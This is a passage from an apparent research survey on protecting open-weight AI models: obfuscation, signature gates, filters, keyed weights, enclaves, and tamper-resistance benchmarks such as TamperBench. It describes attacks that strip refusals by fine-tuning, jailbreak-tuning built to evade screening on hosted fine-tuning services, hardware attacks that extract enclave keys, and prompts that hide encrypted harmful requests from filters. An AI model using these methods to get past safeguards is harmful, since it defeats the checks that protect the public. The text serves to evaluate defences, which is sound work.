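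F only has to exist, so the developer wouldn't have to build it. But R's harmless answers probably depend on its hazardous knowledge in many small ways, and nobody has a method for showing that a suitable F exists for a real model.

### What iO rests on and what it costs

*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) traces the theory from Garg and colleagues' first candidate for all circuits to Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction based on well-founded assumptions. That construction relies partly on elliptic-curve mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to withstand quantum computers. One of them relies on a newly proposed assumption, Equivocal LWE, which has received far less scrutiny than the 3SUM hypothesis had before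 it was disproved.

Computational overhead is a more immediate obstacle. For a program of size *s*, an early line of constructions produced obfuscated programs whose size grew as *s*^10.92, which later work reduced to *s*⁵. For *s* = 1,000, *s*⁵ is 10¹⁵. Diamond iO, a recent design, replaces recursive encryption with simpler matrix operations, and its overhead grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Other methods keep the obfuscated program's size from growing with its running time. But a model's description is itself enormous because it includes all the weights. Jain, Jin and colleagues have studied the limits of compact obfuscation for large programs that can be mostly public. A model with one small secret module would be such a program.

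Working software is much further behind. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) obfuscated a program that only recognises one particular 16-bit string. Obfuscating it took a 32-core machine about seven hours, the result filled 31 gigabytes, and running it once took three hours. The 2026 roadmap of Privacy and Scaling Explorations, a research group of the Ethereum Foundation, still lists as a goal either obfuscation for 64-bit inputs or an estimate of the hardware it would need. Current language models typically choose from more than 100,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so a 64-bit input would hold less than four tokens of prompt. The podcast Zero Knowledge, introducing an interview with the team behind Diamond iO, describes the technology as still far from practical.

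### A proposal to release obfuscated AI

In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) propose obfuscation as a defence against criminals who modify AI systems. Their example is a tool that describes the contents of images. The developer wants to publish it but doesn't want people to use it to study or target individuals.

Critch and Russell point out that a tool trained only on images without people might still generalise well enough to describe people, and that repeating the training could be expensive. They instead suggest writing a simpler program that checks whether an image is acceptable. A combined program then describes the image only if it passes the check. A hacker could remove the check from ordinary software and call the description routine directly, so the developer obfuscates the combined program before releasing it.

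Critch and Russell acknowledge that iO is currently too inefficient for this. They ask whether researchers could make it faster for neural networks in particular, and whether it could rest on safer assumptions so that future AI systems would be less likely to break it.

### A model that opens with a signature

The proposal becomes more useful if approved people can get past the check. Digital signatures make this possible without putting a secret in the released file. The developer has a private signing key, and the program contains a matching public key that can verify signatures but can't create them. The program takes a question and an optional signature, and returns

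- the model's answer, if the check finds the question harmless;
- the model's answer, if the signature is valid for that exact question;
- a refusal, in all other cases.

A vaccine laboratory would send its question to the developer and get back a signature that works for that question only. The attacker may know the whole design, the verification key and the rules of the check. The only secret is the signing key, which never leaves the developer.

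In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a similar system for image classifiers, without obfuscation. A signature-verification circuit runs beside the network, and a switch selects which one supplies the output. Their security proofs assume that users can only query the system. Someone with the files could take the classifier's output before it reaches the switch, without having to forge a signature.

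Ideal obfuscation would prevent that by making it infeasible to separate the check from the ability. The attacker couldn't fine-tune the model or suppress its internal refusal signal, and would have to forge a signature to get a refused answer. It is less clear whether iO would be enough. Valid signatures exist even if nobody can find them, so the signature-gated program and one that always refuses differ on some inputs, and iO's guarantee doesn't cover programs that differ. A proof would need special signature schemes or a stronger form of obfuscation that hides the difference between two programs whenever nobody can find an input on which they differ. Cryptographers have found reasons to doubt that this stronger form is possible for all programs.

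Even perfect obfuscation would leave several problems:

- **Training on permitted outputs.** An attacker can ask millions of allowed questions and train an ordinary model on the answers. The copy would lack the refused answers, but the attacker could fine-tune it on hazardous material without any lock. This is the same ceiling that distillation puts on every lock.
- **Harmless parts.** The check sees one question at a time. If someone can break a dangerous project into questions that are innocent on their own, the program will answer them all. It can't keep a reliable count of suspicious questions either, because the user can always go back to a fresh copy of the file.
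- **Mistakes in the check.** Obfuscation preserves a program's behaviour, including its errors, which the attacker can search for in private.
- **A stolen signing key.** The matching verification key is in every released copy. If the signing key leaks, the developer can't replace it in those copies, so the design fails Kerckhoffs's requirement that users be able to change the key.

Honest users could still run the model offline and ask permitted questions in private. But they couldn't inspect or fine-tune it, and the developer would see every question that needed a signature.

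### What is known about the limits of filters

The check in these designs is a filter, and obfuscation makes it harder to remove but no more accurate. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, every filter fails if it runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights when in use. This holds even if the filter can learn from the model's replies.

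Their main theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a second source that generates prompts about as quickly and a specially built model M′ that produces harmful output when given the second source's prompts. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the two sources apart. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation.

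Solving a standard time-lock puzzle means finding the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. For example, with *n* = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 55 each time, and gets 16. The creator, who knows that 55 is 5 × 11, can get the same answer with less work by replacing the exponent 1,024 with 24. With large primes and a large *t*, the solver may need hours to find an answer the creator can compute in an instant. As far as anyone knows, extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

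In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. The attacker then uses the encrypted request in place of random numbers when generating an innocent-looking prompt. M′ recovers the encrypted request from the prompt, solves the puzzle to decrypt it, and follows it. A filter that runs faster than M′ doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks ordinary to it.

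Ball and colleagues also prove related results:

- If the attacker shares a secret key with the model, or the model has a public key and holds the matching private one, even slower filters fail, as long as their running time is polynomial.
- For every model, there are an altered model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can separate the altered model's harmful outputs from the original's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.
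- Filters that rewrite prompts can also fail, if there are watermarks that survive the same kind of rewriting.

They conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe, but the theorems show only that no such filter works for every model, not that filters fail on any model now in use. M′ follows hidden instructions because its designer built it to. None of the results concerns tampering with weights. The attacker only sends prompts or, for output filters, the model itself is malicious. For a signature-gated model, the results imply that a check much weaker than the model may miss requests the model can decode.

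### The record of hiding keys in software

Programmers have spent decades trying to hide secrets in software that an attacker can run. White-box cryptography is the attempt to build an encryption program whose key stays hidden even from someone who has the complete program. A film-playing app, for example, must hide its key from the customer whose computer it runs on.

The usual approach is to merge the key into lookup tables. Suppose one step of a cipher combines the input x with the secret key k and then applies a public scrambling function S. The programmer can publish a table of the results, S(x combined with k), so that k appears nowhere. But anyone who knows S can work out k from a single entry. Designers therefore disguise each table with random changes that the next table cancels. Someone who understands the construction can look for the changes that cancel each other, as with SpecDef's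 paired layers.

Published white-box versions of the DES and AES ciphers followed this approach without a proof of security, and other researchers broke them. *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) left open whether a secure version of either could exist. In a 2017 public contest, programmers submitted 94 white-box versions of AES, and attackers recovered the key from every one.

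Saxena and Wyseur also proved a general limit for programs that are not approximately learnable, meaning that nobody can efficiently write a good imitation just by querying them. For every such program, they construct a setting in which it is secure if attackers can only query it, but insecure if they have any obfuscated version. In that setting, a separate service gives a password to anyone who submits a program that matches the original on a hidden random input. Attackers can't write such a program by querying the original, but they can submit the obfuscated version if they have it.

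The password service is artificial, but it illustrates that a working copy of a program is useful even to someone who understands nothing about how it works. Whether obfuscation is safe therefore depends on both the program and the system around it. Saxena and Wyseur also show that two obfuscated programs can each be safe alone but unsafe together, which would matter to a developer who releases several models.

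One positive result is that, under standard assumptions, an obfuscated version of one secret-key encryption program can be safely published as a public-key system, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt. The result depends on a mathematical structure designed for the task, which trained neural networks lack.

If a model is approximately learnable, an attacker can use distillation to copy some of its abilities without breaking the obfuscation, so obfuscation can't protect those abilities.

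### Practical designs compared

Developers can already use simpler designs, most of which keep the secret somewhere other than in scrambled code. The table compares these designs with the signature-gated model.

| Design | Where the secret is | Who could extract or replace it | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-gated model | Developer's signing key | A thief who steals the key, or anyone who breaks the obfuscation | Inspection, fine-tuning |
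| Keyed weights | With each approved user | Any approved user, or anyone who can retrain the missing weights | Everything, for those without the key |
| Component on a server | Developer's computers | Anyone who can learn the component from its replies | Offline use, some privacy, permanence |
| Encrypted weights | Developer's decryption key | A thief who steals the key, or anyone who can learn the model from decrypted replies | Speed, offline use, inspection |
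| Secure hardware | Inside each chip | A skilled owner of the machine | Choice of hardware, inspection |

### Weights that need a key

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaLoc, which ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and replaces the weights of the top 5% with zeros. The replaced values are the key, and putting them back restores the model. Later fine-tuning changes only these weights, so the developer can update the model by sending out a new key.

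On a test with 100 categories of images, one classifier got 89% right with the key and 1% without it, the same as guessing. Earlier locking methods had failed once the locked model was fine-tuned for a new task, after which people without the key could get between 76% and 93% right on three image tests.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker with up to a fifth of the relevant data could repair the locked model by fine-tuning it. The best attack reached 28% accuracy on a set of clothing pictures, compared with 93% for the unlocked model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many clothing pictures would usually get around 80% right, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the locked model. Wang and colleagues didn't test distillation, pruning or added modules against AdaLoc, and relied on an earlier analysis instead.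 They also cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to reconstruct the missing weights, but an attacker can use any values that work.

Their theory has a similar gap. It shows that removing the largest 5% of the weights multiplies an upper bound on the variation in the model's outputs by at most 0.95 per layer, which reduces the bound to at most about 19% of its original value after 32 layers. But outputs that vary less can still contain the information, because multiplying them by a constant can restore the variation.

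The threat model leaves out attackers who break into the hardware that stores the key or exploit the rule for choosing which weights to remove. By Kerckhoffs's principle, an evaluator should assume that attackers know this rule. They could infer from it that the missing weights were large, and they could see from the zeros where those weights belong. Wang and colleagues also did not test any model that generates text.

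AdaLoc protects a company's intellectual property by controlling who can use a model. Even if it were unbreakable, anyone with the key would have the complete model and could remove its refusals and pass on a working copy. To target a specified harm, the developer would have to withhold only the weights for the hazardous subject. Shilov and colleagues' gradient masking does roughly this when the developer deletes the biology weights from the released model and keeps a private copy of them.

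### Keeping a component on a server

The developer can keep the missing weights on a server instead of giving them to approved users. The user's machine runs most of the model and sends its intermediate results to the server, which computes the missing part and returns the output. The developer then has the same control over that part as over any hosted model.

The component has to be hard to learn from its replies. Suppose the developer of the toy model withholds the second layer, s = 3h₁ − h₂. A user who sends (1, 0) gets back 3, then sends (0, 1) and gets back −1, which reveals the whole layer in two requests. In the same way, anyone who can choose the inputs and see the exact outputs can reconstruct a linear layer with 1,024 inputs from 1,024 well-chosen requests. A deeper component is harder to copy, and the server can round its replies or return only the final text. But the attacker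 can still train a replacement on the recorded inputs and outputs, just as someone can train ordinary MLPs to imitate DLR-Lock's thin chains.

The model must also be unable to do the harm without the withheld part. If that part only decides whether to refuse, an attacker can run the rest of the model without it. If it contains most of what makes the model capable, the public part is of little use alone, and the release is closer to a hosted service than to an open-weight model. Users must stay online, their intermediate results may reveal what they asked, and the model stops working if the company shuts down the server.

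### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The toy model's second layer has the weights 3 and −1. Suppose the developer adds the secret numbers 412 and 777 to them and publishes the results, 415 and 776. All calculations keep only the last three digits. For a hazardous request, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so the user adds 415 and 776 and gets 191. Someone who doesn't know the secret numbers learns nothing from this result. The developer subtracts the sum of the secret numbers, 189, and recovers the true score of 2.

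This trick handles only addition and multiplication by known numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption can handle any computation, including a complete neural network, but is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing.

Computing on encrypted weights is slow, and it also produces encrypted output, so the user needs the developer to decrypt each answer. If the developer gives the user the decryption key, the user can decrypt the weights as well. Encrypted weights therefore need a server just as a withheld component does, although the server has less to compute. The developer can refuse to decrypt harmful answers, but it has to read the answers to identify them. Obfuscation would remove the need for the server by letting the program decrypt its final answer and nothing else.

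Companies more often consider the reverse arrangement, in which the developer keeps the model and the customer encrypts their requests. This protects the customer's privacy but prevents the developer from screening the requests.

### Secure hardware in the attacker's hands

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's operating system can't read. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the decryption key only to an enclave running approved software. The chip proves what software it is running by signing a report with a key that the manufacturer controls, a step called attestation. The approved software can include filters that the user can't remove.

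Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used a secure processor to build a form of virtual black-box obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues had proved impossible in software alone. The guarantee depends on attackers being unable to extract the secrets stored in the chip.

Enclaves work best when the attacker doesn't own the machine. Wang and colleagues cite Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in enclaves in Google's own cloud. With a released model, the attacker owns the computer, can open the case, and has as much time as they want.

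Two attacks from the autumn of 2025 defeated secure enclaves through physical access to the machine. Battering RAM, by a team that included researchers from KU Leuven, broke enclaves on Intel and AMD processors with a $50 device placed between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail, by a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to attack newer machines with DDR5 memory, and extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel systems. With such keys, the team could also make a machine appear to be using Nvidia's protections for AI chips when it wasn't. A developer's server would send the decryption key to that machine, and the owner could then copy the weights. Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will prevent physical attacks of this kind.

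These attacks still require skill and physical access, and most users of a model would never attempt them. But by the standard for released weights, one successful attack is enough to defeat the safeguard, and the equipment costs very little compared with the millions of dollars it can take to train a model.

Giving every chip its own key doesn't change this. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in a memory chip and uses it to encrypt a network's weights for that chip alone. A file made for one device is useless on another, but each device has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the decrypted weights are the same on every device. So far the team has demonstrated only the basic multiplication step of a neural network, on a 16-by-16 grid of memory cells.

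The key must also fit in the enclave's memory. Wang and colleagues note that ARM's TrustZone, a common type of enclave, typically gives applications around 10 megabytes of secure memory. At two bytes per weight, AdaLoc's key for an image classifier with 60 million weights would take up about 6 megabytes, but 5% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight language model would take up 800 megabytes. Server processors and AI chips have much larger enclaves, but requiring them would exclude people who run models on older or cheaper machines.

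Better hardware could make the weights harder to extract. Banks already use security modules that erase their keys when someone opens the case, and a manufacturer could try to protect an AI server similarly. Users would have to buy approved machines and trust the manufacturer, and they could inspect or fine-tune the model only as far as the approved software allowed. If someone extracted the weights, the manufacturer could revoke that machine's attestation key and fix the next generation of chips, but the copied weights would keep working.

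## Testing a safeguard whose design is public

Nobody has proved a useful lower limit on the effort needed to undo any safeguard that developers can build into open weights today. Confidence in a safeguard therefore has to come from failed attempts to break it. People trust ciphers for the same reason, and cryptographers have spent decades working out how to organise such attempts.

### How ciphers earn trust

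In 1997 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor to DES. The following year it accepted 15 designs, all fully public, and asked everyone to attack them. When Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, was presented at the first conference, cryptographers in the audience found a weakness in it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, which became AES.

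A competition like this gives people reasons to look for flaws. Each team gains if a rival's design fails, and breaking a well-known cipher makes a cryptographer's reputation. Designers also have to state their security claims in numbers, so even an impractical attack can prove a claim wrong. Trying every 128-bit AES key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. In 2011 researchers published an attack that takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, which is still far too many to carry out but shows that the cipher is slightly weaker than its key length suggests.

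Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher. By the early 2010s, they could break a version of 128-bit AES with seven of its ten rounds much faster than by trying every key. The other three rounds are a safety margin. If someone breaks eight rounds, users will have some warning before anyone breaks the full cipher.

*GAUGE* takes this record-keeping further by including a dated history of attacks on ciphers, a record of the resources real attacks required, a machine-readable format for security claims, and a register of timestamped predictions that later events can prove wrong.

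### What tamper-resistance research has so far

Research on tamper resistance already meets the first requirement, since most teams publish their methods and many publish protected weights. Some outsiders also attack other teams' designs, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR and RepNoise. But the designs are new and there have been few attacks. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains only briefly.

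Their own attack on six of these defences consisted only of longer training, and it raised harmfulness by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the largest step size, the harmfulness scores of all six protected models ended within 0.013 of the unprotected model's score. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models.

Claims about how well defences resist tampering have been unreliable. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. They add that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test safeguards in good faith, and that some use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder such tests. A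 competition like NIST's would be impossible under those conditions.

### TamperBench

Defences are hard to compare without a shared test. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues tried to supply such a test in *TAMPERBENCH* (February 2026). They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five of the models were protected versions of the same Llama 3 model, and for these the team used the weights that each defence's inventors had published.

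Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text, as an honest user might. Three use openly harmful data, one of them in a foreign language. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of manipulative prompt. The last manipulates the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

A search program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, for a total of 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 training runs. The attack on internal activity took too much compute to repeat like this. The team discarded every run that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, by more than 10%, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

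Discarding damaged models matters because an attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and answers them competently. Without that rule, the version of one protected model, ReFAT, rated most harmful scored 0% on the general test, down from 40%. Evaluators can misread results from small models in a similar way. After tampering, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 for harmfulness, compared with 0.84 for one with 8 billion. The two refused about equally often, but the small one gave worse answers.

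Every model failed against at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe, even though only 2% of its training data was harmful. Its inventors designed it to evade the screening on hosted fine-tuning services. A later version of TamperBench uses only harmful data for these attacks, since someone who holds the weights has no screening to evade. Fine-tuning a small add-on with harmful data did at least as much harm as fine-tuning the whole model in 14 of the 21 cases, while using less compute. Even harmless fine-tuning tended to make models more harmful.

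Hossain and colleagues name Triplet as the leading defence. It extends circuit breaking by training the model to represent different harmful requests in nearly the same way, so that it can't answer them in detail. Triplet lowered the average harmfulness score across malicious attacks from 0.77 to 0.52, with little loss of general ability. Under the worst attack, however, the score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. An attacker who knows which attack to use is therefore hardly worse off, and this is the result that matters under the standard for released weights. The lower average would only mean that attackers take somewhat longer to find that attack.

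TAR lowered the worst score by more, from 0.88 to about 0.67, but it had already cut the general score from 44% to 16% before any tampering. Hossain and colleagues state that every model above a billion weights exceeded 0.77 under its worst attack, which contradicts their figure for TAR. The ranking also changed in the later version, which used changed attacks and a different grading program. The average there was 0.76 for the unprotected model, 0.70 for Triplet's method and 0.41 for TAR.

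The general test used only 140 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about four points, and some runs will have passed or failed the 10% rule by chance. The nine attacks also don't include the direct edit that Kuo and colleagues used against SEAM and TAR. TamperBench is therefore best at exposing weak defences, and a defence that passed would still need much more testing.

### TamperTest

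TamperBench reports the most harmful model an attacker can get, but not how long the attack takes. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured models throughout the attack. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe.

They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. At each step *t*, they calculated

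TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. A model that answers 40% of the hazardous questions and 65% of the general ones correctly scores 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39. The tamper resistance integral, TRI, is the area under this curve:

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from the start of the attack to its end

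The published values are all below 1, so they amount to the average score over the attack. These are five of the eleven:

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The text of the paper gives TAR's score as 0.161 instead of 0.145, but TAR ranks last either way. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while teaching it to behave safely, beat the unprotected model by only 0.005. That difference means little because each test had only 100 questions. The best-performing model, a small one from Microsoft, had no special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain the result.

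TAR's average safety was 0.917, so the model must have answered only about 8% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would give a safety of 0.75, which suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. Multiplying safety by capability keeps this broken model from ranking near the top, as it would have on safety alone.

The complete curve is still more useful than the area under it, because two models with the same area can differ in whether an attacker gets the accuracy they need. Suppose two models' capability stays at 0.6. One answers 25% of the hazardous questions correctly for the first 250 steps and 65% for the next 250, while the other answers 45% throughout. Both have a TRI of 0.33, but an attacker who needs 60% gets it from the first model after 250 steps and doesn't get it from the second within 500 steps.

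### Why the number of steps is a poor unit

A training step has no fixed size. In the February 2026 comparison by Rosati and colleagues, one step used six examples. In the main attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, one step used about 30,000 tokens of biology papers. Rosati and colleagues also showed that rescaling the weights can change the number of steps without changing the model's behaviour.

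Suppose two safeguards protect the same model, and computing costs $3.60 an hour. An attacker wants the model to score 60% on a test of hazardous knowledge.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the successful run | 2,000 | 200 |
| Time per step | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cost of that run | $1 | $2 |
| Runs needed to find settings that work | 5 | 40 |
| Total cost | $5 | $80 |

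A looks ten times stronger than B when measured in steps, but B costs 16 times as much to break, mostly because the attacker has to search for longer. Neither safeguard would stop an attacker. Casper and colleagues similarly note that in real attacks, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The comparison is fair only if both attacks produce equally useful models. Suppose the $80 attack on B also cuts the model's general score from 65% to 30%, while a $400 attack keeps it at 63%. If the $5 attack on A does no such damage, the right comparison is between $5 and $400. Evaluators should set both the hazardous ability the attacker must reach and the general ability the model must keep, then report the lowest cost of achieving both.

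Because computing gets cheaper, dollar figures need a date, and it helps to give the number of arithmetic operations too. Dollar figures also leave out the cost of training data and expert time. Only the first attacker has to pay the $80 for B, because anyone who learns which settings work can repeat the attack for $2.

### What developers report

Few developers publish anything that an outsider could check in this way. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, and read the documentation for each organisation's most popular 2025 model. These models included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemma 3.

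| Subject | Models whose documentation covers it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
| Tests under tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 of 10 |

gpt-oss was the one exception on tampering tests, since OpenAI published a separate study of malicious fine-tuning for it. Two of the six developers wrote no more than three sentences even about their training data. Casper and colleagues also found no reported tampering tests for any of the image and video generators they checked, although people commonly use those generators to make deepfakes.

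Developers may have run tests they didn't report, and the survey didn't judge the quality of what they had written. Dombrowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from other documents. They found a brief safety evaluation in Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5, apparently run with the safeguards intact, and no published safety evaluations from DeepSeek.

Expectations for testing may be changing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary and ask for audits with full access to the model. Zhipu co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Zhipu's earlier model GLM-4.5 was one of the nine in the survey with no reported tampering tests.

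### What a creditable claim would contain

A developer could state a claim about a safeguard in a form like this invented one:

> An attacker has our released weights and knows how we protected them. With less than $20,000 of computing at December 2026 prices, including failed runs, they cannot fine-tune or directly edit the model to score above 50% on this test of hazardous biology while keeping its general score within five points of the original. Three outside teams tried, each with our training code and that budget, and their best result was 41%.

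The claim names a family of attacks, so readers can see what it leaves out. It doesn't cover attackers who give the model documents to read or train a new model on its outputs. Casper and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet tested tamper-resistant training against attackers who deliberately prune the model, distill it, merge it with another model or store its weights at lower precision. A developer who hasn't tested a safeguard against these attacks shouldn't include them in the claim.

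The budget covers the search as well as the final run. At a dollar a run, TamperBench's search would cost $320 per model, so withstanding a single $1 run is very little evidence that a safeguard is robust. The two thresholds prevent the developer from calling a ruined model safe and an attacker from calling it a success.

The claim is also about the file that people will download. Results for a research version may not carry over if the developer trains the model further before release. Reimplementing a defence can change the result too. When Hossain and colleagues applied two other published defences, the model's general score fell from about 40% to 8%. They suspect their settings for one defence caused the drop, and that its inventors' version might have done better.

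Finally, outsiders have to choose their attacks after studying the defence. TamperBench and TamperTest run the same attacks on every model, which makes results comparable but also lets a developer train against the test. A public test suite is a sensible minimum, like checking a new cipher against the standard codebreaking methods. The NIST competitions went further, because people designed new attacks for each candidate. Developers could encourage the same effort by paying for successful attacks and publishing failed ones, along with the budget for each attack.

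### When an attack fails

A failed attack rules out only that attack, so evaluators have to record it carefully. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) treats a model that hasn't recovered by the end of a 500-step budget as "censored", as medical statisticians treat a patient who is still alive when a trial ends. The correct entry is "more than 500 steps", and evaluators must not average it as if it were 500.

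A search over attack settings can miss the ones that work. If 2% of the possible settings would work, 40 random trials have about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of missing all of them. A guided search like TamperBench's should do better, but it can't find a kind of attack that nobody has included.

A design can also fail after years of scrutiny. SIKE, a method for exchanging secret keys, was based on an idea from 2011, and in July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round of a competition for encryption that can resist quantum computers. By the end of that month, two researchers had published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The idea behind SIKE was about 11 years old by then, while almost no tamper-resistant safeguard has been studied for even three years.

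Evaluators can learn more from a failed attack if they keep going until something succeeds. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research on attacks that fool models with altered inputs, which says evaluators should plot the attacker's success against effort and check that doubling the effort doesn't help. If an attack fails at $1,000 and $2,000 but works at $4,000, the developer knows roughly how much margin the safeguard has, just as cryptographers do when they break seven of a cipher's ten rounds.

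A measurement taken before any attack may help evaluators choose which models to attack hardest, though it can't show that a model is safe. *Measure, Don't Optimize* estimated how much of the removed knowledge each unlearned model could still access. This estimate had a correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps to recovery, so models with more accessible knowledge tended to recover sooner.

### When the test is only a proxy

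Even a perfect search would be limited by the test it uses. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no benchmark that directly tests whether a model can help with, for example, a biological weapon, and they warn that publishing one could be a security risk. Evaluators therefore rely on proxies such as WMDP-Bio and compliance tests.

These proxies can be wrong in either direction. As with the filtered models, a higher WMDP-Bio score may reflect only test-taking tricks, and a model that scores near guessing may still be useful to someone who gives it the right papers. TamperBench's harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

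Hossain and colleagues compared tests on 48 combinations of model and attack. Changes in a model's harmfulness score after tampering correlated with changes in its score on a second set of harmful requests (0.71) and on two other measures of harmful behaviour (0.66 and 0.54). Changes on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, had no correlation with changes on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures. So an MMLU-Pro score may not show whether a tampered model still has the practical skills an attacker would need.

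One partial solution is to publish the safeguard, the attacks and the budgets, and keep only the most hazardous test questions secret. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the safeguard doesn't depend on the questions staying secret and evaluators can replace them after a leak. Government institutes or other vetted testers could run these tests on tampered models and publish the scores. Other researchers would then have to trust scores they couldn't fully reproduce.

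## Release decisions when safeguards are assumed to fail

If a developer can't show that a model's safeguards will survive tampering, it can still decide whether to publish the model by judging what the model could do without those safeguards. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open release from how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker will change. They therefore attacked their own model before releasing it. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build a comparable model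 from scratch.

The team trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability intact. They then tried to make one version as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and expert data, and another at hacking.

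They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss did as follows on four biology tests:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
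| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

On the third test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed that ability. The altered model still fell well short of experts at debugging protocols. In separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

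Training for hacking achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had no refusals on these tasks for training to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching software for flaws offline, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

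OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. A year later, the reassuring result on hacking was no longer a good guide to open-weight models in general, because GLM-5.3 could build complete attack tools.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

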